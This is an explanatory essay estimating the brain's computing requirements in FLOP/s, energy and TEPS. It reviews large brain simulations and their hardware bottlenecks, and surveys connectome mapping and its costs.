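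Two more numbers turn this into an estimate for the brain. One is the share of the brain's capacity that does the program's job. The other is a correction for everything human vision does better, such as coping with unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith multiplies by the correction and divides by the share:

| | Share of the visual cortex | Share of the whole brain | Correction | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
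|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1 to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith says that both numbers are guesses. The share may not have a true value, and he compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. In mice, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images, also represent the animal's own movements. In a study of 307 V1 neurons in monkeys, the picture on view explained more than 15% of the variation in spiking for only about half of the cells. The estimate also depends on the choice of program. EfficientDet-D7, which locates the objects in a picture as well as naming them, needs 300 times as much computation per image.

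The calculation is more useful for finding what a given total would require us to assume. A total well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 does less than a hundred-thousandth of what V1 does. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that the counting range is not far too low. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, an online essay that makes a similar comparison, also disclaims sharp bounds.

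### The energy ceiling

Physics sets a minimum price for forgetting. When a device erases a bit, it ends in the same state whether the bit was 0 or 1, so it has fewer possible states than before. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy, a measure of the number of possible microscopic arrangements, fall in this way. The device must therefore release heat into its surroundings. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the least amount per bit:

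E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experiments support the principle. In one cited by *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025), Bérut and colleagues stored a bit in the position of a tiny particle held by laser light and erased it using close to the minimum energy.

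The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Twenty watts is a high estimate of the brain's power use, and perhaps 40% of that energy goes to upkeep instead of signalling, but correcting for both lowers the result by much less than a factor of ten.

Converting bit erasures into FLOP/s requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. In ordinary computer arithmetic, multiplying two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, which erases at least 8 bits unless the machine saves an input. The intermediate steps erase more, about 512 bits in an efficient digital design.

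| Bits erased per operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| 8 (8-bit result only) | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| 512 (8-bit digital multiplication) | about 10¹⁹ |

These are upper limits for an ideal computer that does standard arithmetic using as much power as the brain. Applying them to the brain assumes that a computer needs at most about one FLOP to replace each bit the brain erases, which Landauer's principle does not imply.

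The main objection comes from reversible computing. The physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computation can use arbitrarily little energy if every step preserves enough information to be reversed, although it then takes more time and memory. For example, a machine can reverse a multiplication if it keeps one of the inputs. A brain that worked this way could compute a lot while erasing very little information.

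Brains might also use their physics to compute some results efficiently. An analog circuit can multiply two electric currents with four to eight transistors, whereas an 8-bit digital multiplication takes about 3,000. If neurons use similar shortcuts, a digital computer may need many FLOP to reproduce a process in which the brain erases few bits.

Some of the physicists Carlsmith consulted still expect the ceiling to hold. Jess Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of discarding information. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to extract an answer such as whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right. Jared Kaplan expects roughly one erasure per operation in any computing system, because a system can do little that is useful with a bit before discarding it. Another argument is that a brain that spent thousands of times the minimum energy on each operation,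 as conventional computers do, would gain almost nothing by making its steps reversible.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano was less sure, since brains may have relied on reversible steps from the start. Living cells can also come close to the Landauer limit. Kempes and colleagues calculated in 2017 that cells build proteins using only about ten times the minimum energy. Carlsmith concludes that the brain's abilities are unlikely to require more FLOP/s than the ceiling, but he does not consider the method conclusive.

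*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain very near the Landauer limit. The paper estimates that the brain performs at most 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and counts 128 bits per operation. That gives a Landauer minimum of 2.37 watts, close to the roughly 3 watts the paper assigns to computing and communication. But 128 bits is the size of two high-precision numbers on a digital computer, and nobody has shown that neurons work to such precision. With two 8-bit numbers per operation, the minimum would be 0.3 watts, about a tenth of the paper's figure for the brain's actual use.

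Such results depend on what one counts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only if they specify the system's boundary, how much noise they ignore and which costs they include. It calls limits on Landauer's scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) likewise says that modern computers use many orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the minimum.

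Even if the ceiling of 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is sound, it applies only to matching what the brain can do. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation that tracks chemical concentrations would need 10²⁵ FLOP/s, more than a thousand times as much. The two figures are compatible because simulating a physical process in detail can take far more computation than the process itself performs.

### Counting messages

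A large computer can spend more time moving data than calculating with it. Supercomputer engineers therefore use a separate test, the Graph500 benchmark, in which a machine searches a huge random network of points and links. The score is the number of links the machine follows each second, called traversed edges per second (TEPS).

*Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS). It treats the brain as a network in which neurons are the points, synapses are the edges between them, and each spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second per neuron, the brain performs between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

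This measure may suit brain models better than FLOP/s does, because researchers can count spikes, but nobody knows what counts as an operation in a brain. Communication also seems to take a substantial share of the brain's energy. AI Impacts estimates that the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy to send signals along axons. Schons expects communication to be a heavy burden on the GPUs that run a human emulation, too. AI Impacts regards its figure as a lower bound on the communication required for an emulation that includes neurons' connections and firing.

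In 2014 the fastest machine on the Graph500 list reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, barely inside the range estimated for the brain. NVIDIA has since reported a record 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, well into the upper half of the range, from a run on 8,192 of its H100 GPUs that topped the November 2025 list. But the network in that run had 35 trillion links, and AI Impacts estimates that the brain has five to nine times as many. The links were also much simpler than synapses, because the benchmark does not require a link to change strength or to have an effect that rises and fades over many milliseconds. AI Impacts' estimate also leaves out all communication inside neurons.

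### How the estimates compare

| Starting point | Whole brain |
|---|---|
| Synaptic operations | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Retina: detecting edges and movement | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions/s |
| Retina: predicting spikes | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Energy | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ operations/s |
| Messages between neurons | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS |

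For comparison, LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that leads the November 2026 TOP500 ranking, reached 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the ranking's main test, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Only the energy ceiling and the upper part of the range from retinal spikes exceed that speed.

Most of the estimates overlap between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The TEPS figure multiplies synapses by firing rate, as Carlsmith's count does, so the two could hardly differ by much. The visual cortex estimate contains independent evidence, the measured compute of a working program, but it also relies on two guesses that widen its range to more than four orders of magnitude. The energy ceiling does not depend on synapse counts, but it is so high that it is equally consistent with a brain that needs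 10¹³ FLOP/s and one that needs 10¹⁹.

None of these figures is the minimum needed to match the brain's abilities. Carlsmith shows how much counting parts can overestimate compute, using the example of the V100, an NVIDIA chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ the chip actually performs. Counting the brain's parts may overestimate in the same way. The brain is made of slow, unreliable cells and evolved without ever being redesigned from scratch, so a program might get the same results with much less computation. For example, a computer can multiply two 32-bit numbers in one FLOP, while a person doing it mentally uses an enormous number of spikes.

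People can also have enough computing power without knowing how to write the software. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. By his measure he was right, since in 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000 and ran at roughly his estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, but nobody at the time had a program that could make one behave like a person.

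In the comments on *Brain efficiency*, a LessWrong essay, its author argues that the shortage is of algorithms. If we knew what remains unknown about the brain, he writes, about 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized artificial network. That works out to one GPU per copy, whereas Schons expects a single human emulation to need about 20,000.

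## Large simulations run on supercomputers

Since 2020, several groups have run brain models with tens of billions of neurons, so the estimates above can now be compared with working programs. These runs provide good evidence about how fast the models run, but much less evidence about whether they behave like brains.

| | Blue Brain, 2015 | K computer, 2020 | Fudan, 2024 | Fugaku, 2025 | CerebroSim, 2026 |
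|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled tissue | piece of rat cortex | human cerebellum | human brain | mouse cortex | human brain |
| Neurons | 31,000 | 68 billion | 86 billion | 9 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 37 million | — | 47.8 trillion | 26 billion | 100 trillion |
| Neuron model | multi-compartment | spiking | point | multi-compartment | point |
| Machine | IBM Blue Gene/Q | K computer | 14,012 GPUs | 145,728 nodes | 18,432 nodes |
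| Slowdown | — | 578 | 65 to 119 | up to 32 | not reported |
| Source of wiring | rules based on cell shapes | layered sheets of cells | one person's MRI scans | cell data and a regional atlas | MRI scans |
| Plasticity | none | — | none | none | none |
| Validation | experiments on rats | activity patterns seen in animals | brain scans, one visual task | test of speed | firing plots of 5,638 neurons |

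### Detailed neurons in a rat and a mouse

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, built the smallest of these models and compared it with the widest range of experiments. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), Markram and colleagues modelled 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex. They had measured only a sample of its neurons and connections, so a program filled in the rest by placing model cells at realistic densities and forming synapses where their branches came close together, up to the numbers found in real tissue. The model had 207 types of neuron and reproduced a range of results from brain slices and living animals without further tuning.

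Ten years later, a Japanese and American team simulated an entire mouse cortex with neurons of similar detail. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) says the team combined measurements of single cells with an atlas of the connections between regions. The model includes 86 regions, and each neuron has hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to compute, and that much smaller models with similar detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

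The model covers only 13 to 14% of the mouse's neurons and lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. The Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows it only in a resting state. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a brain model can run on a supercomputer and still be unfinished or wrong.

The run does provide a measured cost for detailed neurons. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for it. If that speed belongs to the same run as the 32-second figure, one second of mouse cortex took

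7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 32 s ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per neuron. This is roughly 4,000 times the estimate for a five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, and more than double the figure for the deep network that imitated a pyramidal cell. At the same cost per neuron, a human brain would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to run in real time, a thousand times LineShine's measured speed. More efficient software might reduce that figure considerably.

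Point neurons need far less computing power. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 32 vision-related areas of the macaque monkey's cortex, each reduced to a patch of one square millimetre. The model has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, almost as many synapses as the mouse cortex model. It ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs, while the mouse cortex model occupied most of one of the world's largest supercomputers.

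Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but this projection doesn't mean the simulation would run at a useful speed. If the time per neuron stayed the same, it would run about 21,000 times slower than real time, taking about six hours to simulate each second of brain activity.

### Human-scale numbers of simple neurons

The cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, is a natural first target for a human-scale simulation. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes a model run with software designed for networks arranged in layered sheets. When tested on the optokinetic response, a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene, the model produced activity patterns like those seen in animals. Simulating one second of activity took nearly ten minutes. At the 2025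 Osaka Expo, the Japanese research institute RIKEN presented a simulation of about 86 billion human neurons, run on Fugaku, the supercomputer it developed with Fujitsu.

#### The Fudan model

The best-documented simulation with as many neurons as a human brain was run at Fudan University. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, preprint 2022, journal article 2024) describes the model, which was built from MRI scans of one of its authors. The scans divide the brain into 23,863 small blocks called voxels, and each voxel receives neurons in proportion to its volume of grey matter. A diffusion scan, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, provides the probability of a connection between each pair of voxels. The program then draws individual synapses at random from those probabilities.

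Only 0.72% of the voxel pairs have any connection, which leaves about 4 million measured connection strengths for 47.8 trillion synapses, or one for every 12 million synapses. A diffusion scan also can't show which way signals travel along a fibre.

Lu and colleagues give an average of 1,000 inputs for each neuron outside the cerebellum and 100 for each neuron inside it. These averages imply 23.9 trillion synapses, exactly half the reported total. The model probably gives each connection two kinds of receptor, which the total counts separately. Either way, a cortical neuron in the model has far fewer synapses than a real one, which has around 10,000. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the work, Wang and Aimone (2024) put the model's synapse count at roughly a tenth of the brain's.

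The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons averaged 7 spikes per second, 79 times slower at 15 spikes and 119 times slower at 30. Quadrupling the activity less than doubled the computing time, so a large part of that time doesn't depend on spikes. Even at the fastest of these speeds, simulating five years of a child's experience would take 325 years, and this model would learn nothing because its synapses never change. Wang and Aimone argue that models should ideally run much faster than real time, since learning and many brain disorders unfold over weeks or months.

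Lu and colleagues also fitted the model to functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. An equation converts the model's firing rates into the blood signal a scanner would detect. An algorithm compares this signal with the real scan at each time point and adjusts the synapse strengths in each voxel to bring the two closer. The average correlation across voxels reached 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the comparison used the same scans as the fitting, so the figure mostly measures how well the algorithm can follow a signal it is given.

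The fitted model was also much smaller than the full-size model of 86 billion neurons. It had 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and the team used its results to set the synapse strengths in the full-size run. Lu and colleagues report that larger networks produce very similar blood signals. This similarity saves a great deal of computing, but it also makes the two networks very hard to distinguish using scans, so a match with the scans can't confirm that the individual neurons and synapses are right.

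A somewhat harder test used a visual task, in which one author rated 30 pictures for pleasantness during a scan. The team injected that person's recorded activity into the model's primary visual area and let it spread through the network, without refitting the other regions to the new scans. The correlation between the simulated and real signals averaged 0.53, and was 0.35 in the brainstem and 0.79 in the cerebellum.

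The team then trained a formula to predict the ratings from the real brain's responses. When they applied it to the model's responses, its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the ratings, which accounts for about a third of their variation. However, the model received a recording from a brain that had processed the pictures, rather than the pictures themselves, and that recording may already have contained much of the information about the ratings.

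Scientists may use simulations smaller than the full-size runs for research. *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain* (2024), a later study with the Fudan platform, simulated 9.45 million neurons, about one for every 9,000 in the largest run.

#### CerebroSim

Feng and colleagues, at Sun Yat-sen University, built CerebroSim in much the same way, from MRI and diffusion scans and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. It has twice as many synapses as the Fudan model and, unlike that model, includes transmission delays. The scans divide the brain into 19,968 voxels averaging 4.3 million neurons each, and statistical rules determine the connections between individual neurons. The program draws synapse strengths and delays from normal distributions. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a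 whole brain.

The main computation took up to 2,930 seconds, or about 49 minutes, but Feng and colleagues do not report how much brain time it covered. If it covered 10 seconds, the simulation ran about 290 times slower than real time, and if it covered 100 seconds, about 29 times slower.

The validation of CerebroSim consists of two plots of spikes from 5,638 neurons in four voxels, one for a normal brain and one for a brain with epilepsy. The neurons fire steadily in the normal condition, while their firing is more irregular and clustered in the epileptic one. The sample is one neuron in 15 million, and the paper describes the patterns without comparing them with recordings from a patient or an animal. It also acknowledges an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking models and functional MRI signals. CerebroSim is therefore very weak evidence about how a brain works, though it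 is strong evidence about what a supercomputer can run.

### The projection for JUPITER

Some reports have described a projected simulation as if it had already been run. Golosio and colleagues, many of them at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, wrote that their method could simulate 2 × 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (one that performs at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). The human cortex has about that many neurons. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the team had demonstrated that a network of this size could run on JUPITER.

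The largest network that Golosio and colleagues simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. Its wiring was random, with 11,250 inputs to each neuron. The projected network has 87 times as many neurons and 39 times as many synapses.

For larger networks, the team ran four processes that each built a share of the network as if thousands of others were building the rest. This shows whether the network would fit in memory and how long it would take to construct, but not how fast it would run, because no spikes pass between the parts.

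The full run does not appear to have happened since. *Continuous benchmarking*, by the group's Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues (2026), describes software for making speed tests repeatable. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* (June 2026) describes a project that maps the brain at cellular scale but does not simulate its activity.

### Limits of memory and communication

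CerebroSim sustained 24.44 PFLOP/s, or 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Each of its nodes has a peak speed of 120.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so the combined peak was

18,432 × 120.6 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s,

and the program used about 1.1% of it. In the TOP500 ranking's main test, which solves a large set of linear equations, LineShine reaches about 80% of the peak speed of all its nodes.

Feng and colleagues also report scaling efficiencies of 91% and 94%, which measure how closely the program's speed keeps up as they add nodes. A program can scale almost perfectly while using only a hundredth of each node's arithmetic capacity.

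#### Moving data within a node

Much of the loss comes from memory. When a spike arrives, the processor finds the list of synapses it has to serve. For each one, it reads the target neuron, the strength and the delay, and then does very little arithmetic with them. The fast memory in a LineShine node supplies about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second. Suppose that each synapse takes up 12 bytes and needs two operations. The node could then perform at most

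(8 × 10¹² ÷ 12) × 2 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s,

which is 1.1% of its peak. The exact match with the measured figure is luck, because the sizes are assumptions and the program also has to update neurons. But the calculation shows that memory traffic alone could hold a program to about 1% of peak.

Memory access also slows the simulation because the synapses of one sending neuron sit next to each other in memory, but their targets are scattered. Processors normally hide such delays by fetching data before they need it. In CerebroSim, fetching one synapse ahead helped most, while fetching further ahead loaded data that the program often didn't use.

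Spikes from different neurons can also reach the same target in the same step. If two processor threads update that target at once, one update may overwrite the other. Many programs prevent this with locks that make one thread wait. CerebroSim instead assigns each target neuron to a single thread, so no two threads update the same neuron.

#### Sending spikes between nodes

Spikes also have to travel between nodes, usually in small messages. Messages in CerebroSim average 357 bytes, but the network links approach full speed only with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes. Sent separately, such small messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity. The average process has to send messages to about 19,000 others, and a few brain regions produce much more traffic than the rest.

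CerebroSim bundles messages going the same way and splits them at relay points. It can also often send spikes while the processors do other work, because the model includes the brain's signal delays and a spike takes 76 time steps on average to reach its target. Together these methods made the application 59% to 262% faster than with a standard broadcast, in which every process receives all the spikes and discards those it doesn't need.

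The Fudan team had the same problem. Its GPUs exchange spikes once per simulated millisecond, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. At a slowdown of 65, each step takes 65 milliseconds of real time. The team cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to about half by placing strongly connected neurons on the same GPU and balancing the load.

Arithmetic was less of a constraint. Wang and Aimone estimate that the run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a tenth of an exascale machine's capacity. With 47.8 trillion synapses and neurons firing 7 times per simulated second, the model processed about 5 × 10¹² synaptic events per second of computing time. That is about 20,000 FLOP per event, compared with 1 to 100 in Carlsmith's estimate.

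#### The growing gap

Faster processors alone will not solve this. In their 2025 review, Zanichelli and colleagues likewise identify memory capacity and the connections between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-scale models. Data movement has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami and colleagues calculated that the peak speed of server hardware had tripled every two years over the previous two decades, while memory bandwidth had grown by a factor of 1.6 and interconnect bandwidth by 1.4. Over 20 years, these rates compound to increases of about 60,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory bandwidth and 29-fold for interconnect bandwidth.

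Wang and Aimone speculate that more realistic models, with dendrites and learning, could eventually need more computation for neurons than for synapses, which would use more of the processors' capacity. The mouse cortex simulation had hundreds of compartments per neuron but still used less than 2% of Fugaku's speed.

### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

Memory also limits how large a model can be. CerebroSim's human-scale network needs at least 4,608 nodes, with 2.7 petabytes of memory in total. Feng and colleagues found two ways to save memory and measured both on a small part of the brain. Leaving out index entries for neurons with no targets on a given process reduced memory use to 65% of the original. Not storing synapses at all reduced it to 21.8%.

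The second method relies on a pseudo-random number generator, a formula whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. CerebroSim calculates a seed from the sending neuron's identity number and a few other items. Each time the neuron fires, the program restarts the generator and obtains the same targets, strengths and delays as before. The memory that process i needs then shrinks from the order of

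α_i N + E_i  to  α_i N,

where N is the number of neurons in the whole model, E_i is the number of synapses that process i would otherwise store, and α_i is the fraction of all neurons with at least one target there. Memory no longer grows with the number of synapses.

This works because the network was random to begin with, so a few gigabytes of scan data, some averages and a seed specify all 100 trillion synapses. But nobody knows a short rule that would generate a particular child's wiring. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of 100 trillion arbitrary targets would take up about 450 terabytes, not counting strengths or delays. Since most connections are local, a more compact code could shorten the list, but it would still have to record every way the child's brain differs from the code's general rule.

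Searching for a seed that produces the right brain wouldn't work either, because a 64-bit seed can generate only about 10¹⁹ different networks, while the number of possible wirings has hundreds of trillions of digits.

Learning causes a related problem. If experience strengthens a synapse, the generator will still return the old strength the next time the neuron fires. Feng and colleagues therefore limit the method to static synapses. A program could keep a separate list of changes and apply them after each regeneration. At 12 bytes per entry, changes to 1% of the synapses would take up 12 terabytes, which is easily manageable. If years of learning altered most of the synapses, the list would need nearly as much storage as the method was meant to save.

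A brain-like model that doesn't copy a particular child could still benefit from having its initial wiring generated from rules and then storing what it learns, provided the rules capture the structure a developing brain needs.

An individual's wiring could still fit on current machines. Golosio and colleagues store each synapse separately and fit 2.5 billion of them on a GPU with 64 gigabytes of memory, or at most 25 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would need 2.5 petabytes. The LineShine nodes in the CerebroSim run have 10.6 petabytes of memory, but only 1.2 petabytes of it is fast, so most of the synapses would have to go in slower memory. A faithful copy of someone's wiring would therefore probably run more slowly than CerebroSim's random network.

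Fudan's storage method is less clear. Golosio and colleagues write that the Fudan model does not store information about individual synapses, but Lu and colleagues describe tables that list the neurons connected to each neuron. The 14,012 GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or 224 terabytes in total. This is 4.7 bytes for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses, enough for a compact address but very little else.

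### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers have circuits that imitate neurons and synapses, usually with memory placed next to the processing circuits so that data has less far to travel. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on 1,152 chips. These numbers are the machine's capacity, and users still have to supply the wiring and parameters for any brain model they run on it.

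At full capacity it has only about 110 synapses per neuron. Seventy-five such machines could hold as many neurons as a human brain, but matching CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses would take about 780. Lu and colleagues doubt that existing neuromorphic systems can run a human-scale model, because the systems have too little hardware and the brain's long-range connections are so uneven. Wang and Aimone are more hopeful. They think neuromorphic hardware may cope better than GPUs as models include more of the brain's variety, because GPUs work best when every neuron follows the same equations.

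## Measurements of brain wiring and brain activity

The human-scale simulations used randomly generated synapses because nobody has mapped the real ones. A good model needs both a synapse map and recordings of brain activity, preferably from the same animal. Researchers have to record the activity while the animal is alive and map the synapses after it dies.

### From a brain to a wiring diagram

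To make a connectome, researchers first fix the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place. They then stain it, cut it into very thin slices and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes this process for the brain and nerve cord of a female fruit fly. The team cut 7,010 slices, each 45 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), with a total thickness of only 0.3 millimetres. They collected the slices on a tape that runs through the microscope. Each pixel covers 4 by 4 nanometres, fine enough to show the gap between two neurons at a synapse, which is 10 to 20 nanometres wide. A light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, and some of a fly's nerve fibres are thinner than that.

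Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. One such program, the flood-filling network, starts at a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same cell (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). These programs sometimes split one neuron into several pieces or merge two neurons into one. A merge is especially harmful to a brain model because it gives one cell another cell's connections.

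Researchers find and correct these errors by hand, a process called proofreading. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) report in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* that this is now the largest cost in making a connectome. They found that some simple measures of the whole network settle towards stable values as corrections accumulate, which helps a team estimate when further work will change them little. But a network can have the right overall statistics while many of its individual connections are wrong, so an emulation might need proofreading well past that point.

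Mapping connectomes has become much faster. Biologists spent 15 years on the first worm connectome, tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29 experts proofread the male fruit fly connectome over three years, a total of 44 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is about half an hour per neuron. Mouse neurons are much larger and have more branches, and Schons says proofreading one can take 40 hours or more.

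Newer software may remove most of this labour. PATHFINDER, a Google tool, learned from thousands of verified neurons what real ones look like, and it rejects a proposed join if the result looks implausible. Schons credits it with reducing human proofreading about 80-fold, to a rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain of 440 cubic millimetres would need

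4.4 × 10¹¹ µm³ ÷ 67,200 µm³ per hour ≈ 6.5 million hours,

or about 3,300 person-years. That is 75 times the labour for the male fly, but within reach of a large, well-funded project.

### Expansion microscopy and molecular barcodes

Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, enlarges the tissue itself. Researchers fill the tissue with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies. The polymer swells and can stretch the tissue to 20 times its original width. A light microscope can then distinguish structures that were previously too close together. Zanichelli and colleagues report an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex, enough to trace its neurons.

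The method also reveals some of the chemistry that electron microscopy misses. Researchers can wash expanded tissue with fluorescent dyes that attach to particular proteins, such as the receptors for a neurotransmitter.

Molecular barcodes make the tracing easier. Researchers cause each neuron to produce its own combination of marker proteins, and software can then match two fragments of the same cell even if there is a gap between them. One system for flies, Bitbow, uses five colours of protein in three parts of the cell. Each of the 15 colour-and-place combinations can be present or absent, so the number of codes with at least one marker is

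2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767.

A fly has more neurons than there are barcodes, but the barcodes can still help as long as neighbouring neurons rarely share one. The non-profit E11 Bio is developing barcodes for the mouse. Neurons have to make the barcode proteins while they are alive, so barcodes would not help to map a human brain donated after death.

Researchers have demonstrated fine resolution, fast imaging of whole mouse brains, and barcodes, but in separate experiments. X-ray microscopy, another option, can image thicker slices but has resolved single synapses only under specialised laboratory conditions.

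### What researchers have mapped

The table lists the largest map at the level of single synapses for each animal.

| Animal | Tissue | Share of brain | Neurons | Synapses | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | whole nervous system | 100% | about 300 | 5,000 to 6,200 | complete |
| Fruit fly | male brain and nerve cord | 100% | 166,700 | 125 million | complete |
| Zebrafish larva | whole brain | nearly 100% | about 140,000 | — | under way |
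| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 0.2% | 120,000 | 523 million | a small fraction |
| Human | about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 0.00007% | 16,000 | 150 million | 104 neurons at release |

The worm's 1986 wiring diagram combined data from several animals. Biologists have since mapped the wiring of about ten individual worms, including both sexes and five stages of development.

FlyWire, an online project in which scientists and trained proofreaders correct fly maps, published the first complete wiring map of an adult fly's brain in October 2024. The brain came from a female and has 139,255 neurons. A map of a male followed in September 2026. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, still attached to the brain, so researchers can trace a signal's path from the eyes to the legs. The male map has 2.5 times as many synapses as the FlyWire map but only 1.2 times as many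 neurons, so part of the difference in synapses probably comes from how each team detected and counted them.

The two flies are mostly similar. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain either exist only in males or look different in females. These few cells have many connections, and 12% of the male's brain neurons are wired somewhat differently. The similarity makes it reasonable to combine data from several flies in one generic model, although the differences would matter for behaviour such as courtship.

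The zebrafish larva will probably be the first vertebrate with a complete connectome. Google Research's *Open datasets* already describes it as the first, but the 2026 version of the connectome is a draft. According to Janelia's project page, *Fish Fire&Wire*, proofreading will take about 35 person-years in total, and laboratories with early access have agreed not to submit papers based on the data before December 2027. The map is especially valuable because the researchers recorded the same fish's brain activity before slicing its brain. The map contains 140,000 neurons, well above the usual estimate of 100,000 for a larva.

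Harvard University and Google released a separate fish dataset, Fish1, which contains 187,053 cell bodies. About 41,000 of them have molecular labels distinguishing cells that excite their neighbours from cells that inhibit them.

Maps of mammal brains still cover only tiny samples. The mouse sample comes with recordings from about 75,000 of the same animal's neurons. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. Google Research's collection, which includes the fish and fly maps of 2026, still has only one human sample. A whole human brain would require more than a million blocks that size. Januszewski and Jain call the male fly's brain map the largest so far by number of neurons.

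### Costs and storage

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 money, and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. For 86 billion human neurons, the totals would be

86 × 10⁹ × $100 = $8.6 trillion

86 × 10⁹ × $1 = $86 billion.

The first figure is far beyond any scientific budget, while the second is comparable to the cost of a very large space programme. In their shorter summary, Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030. This is optimistic, because the cost took almost 40 years to fall by a factor of 165 and would now have to fall a hundredfold in about five.

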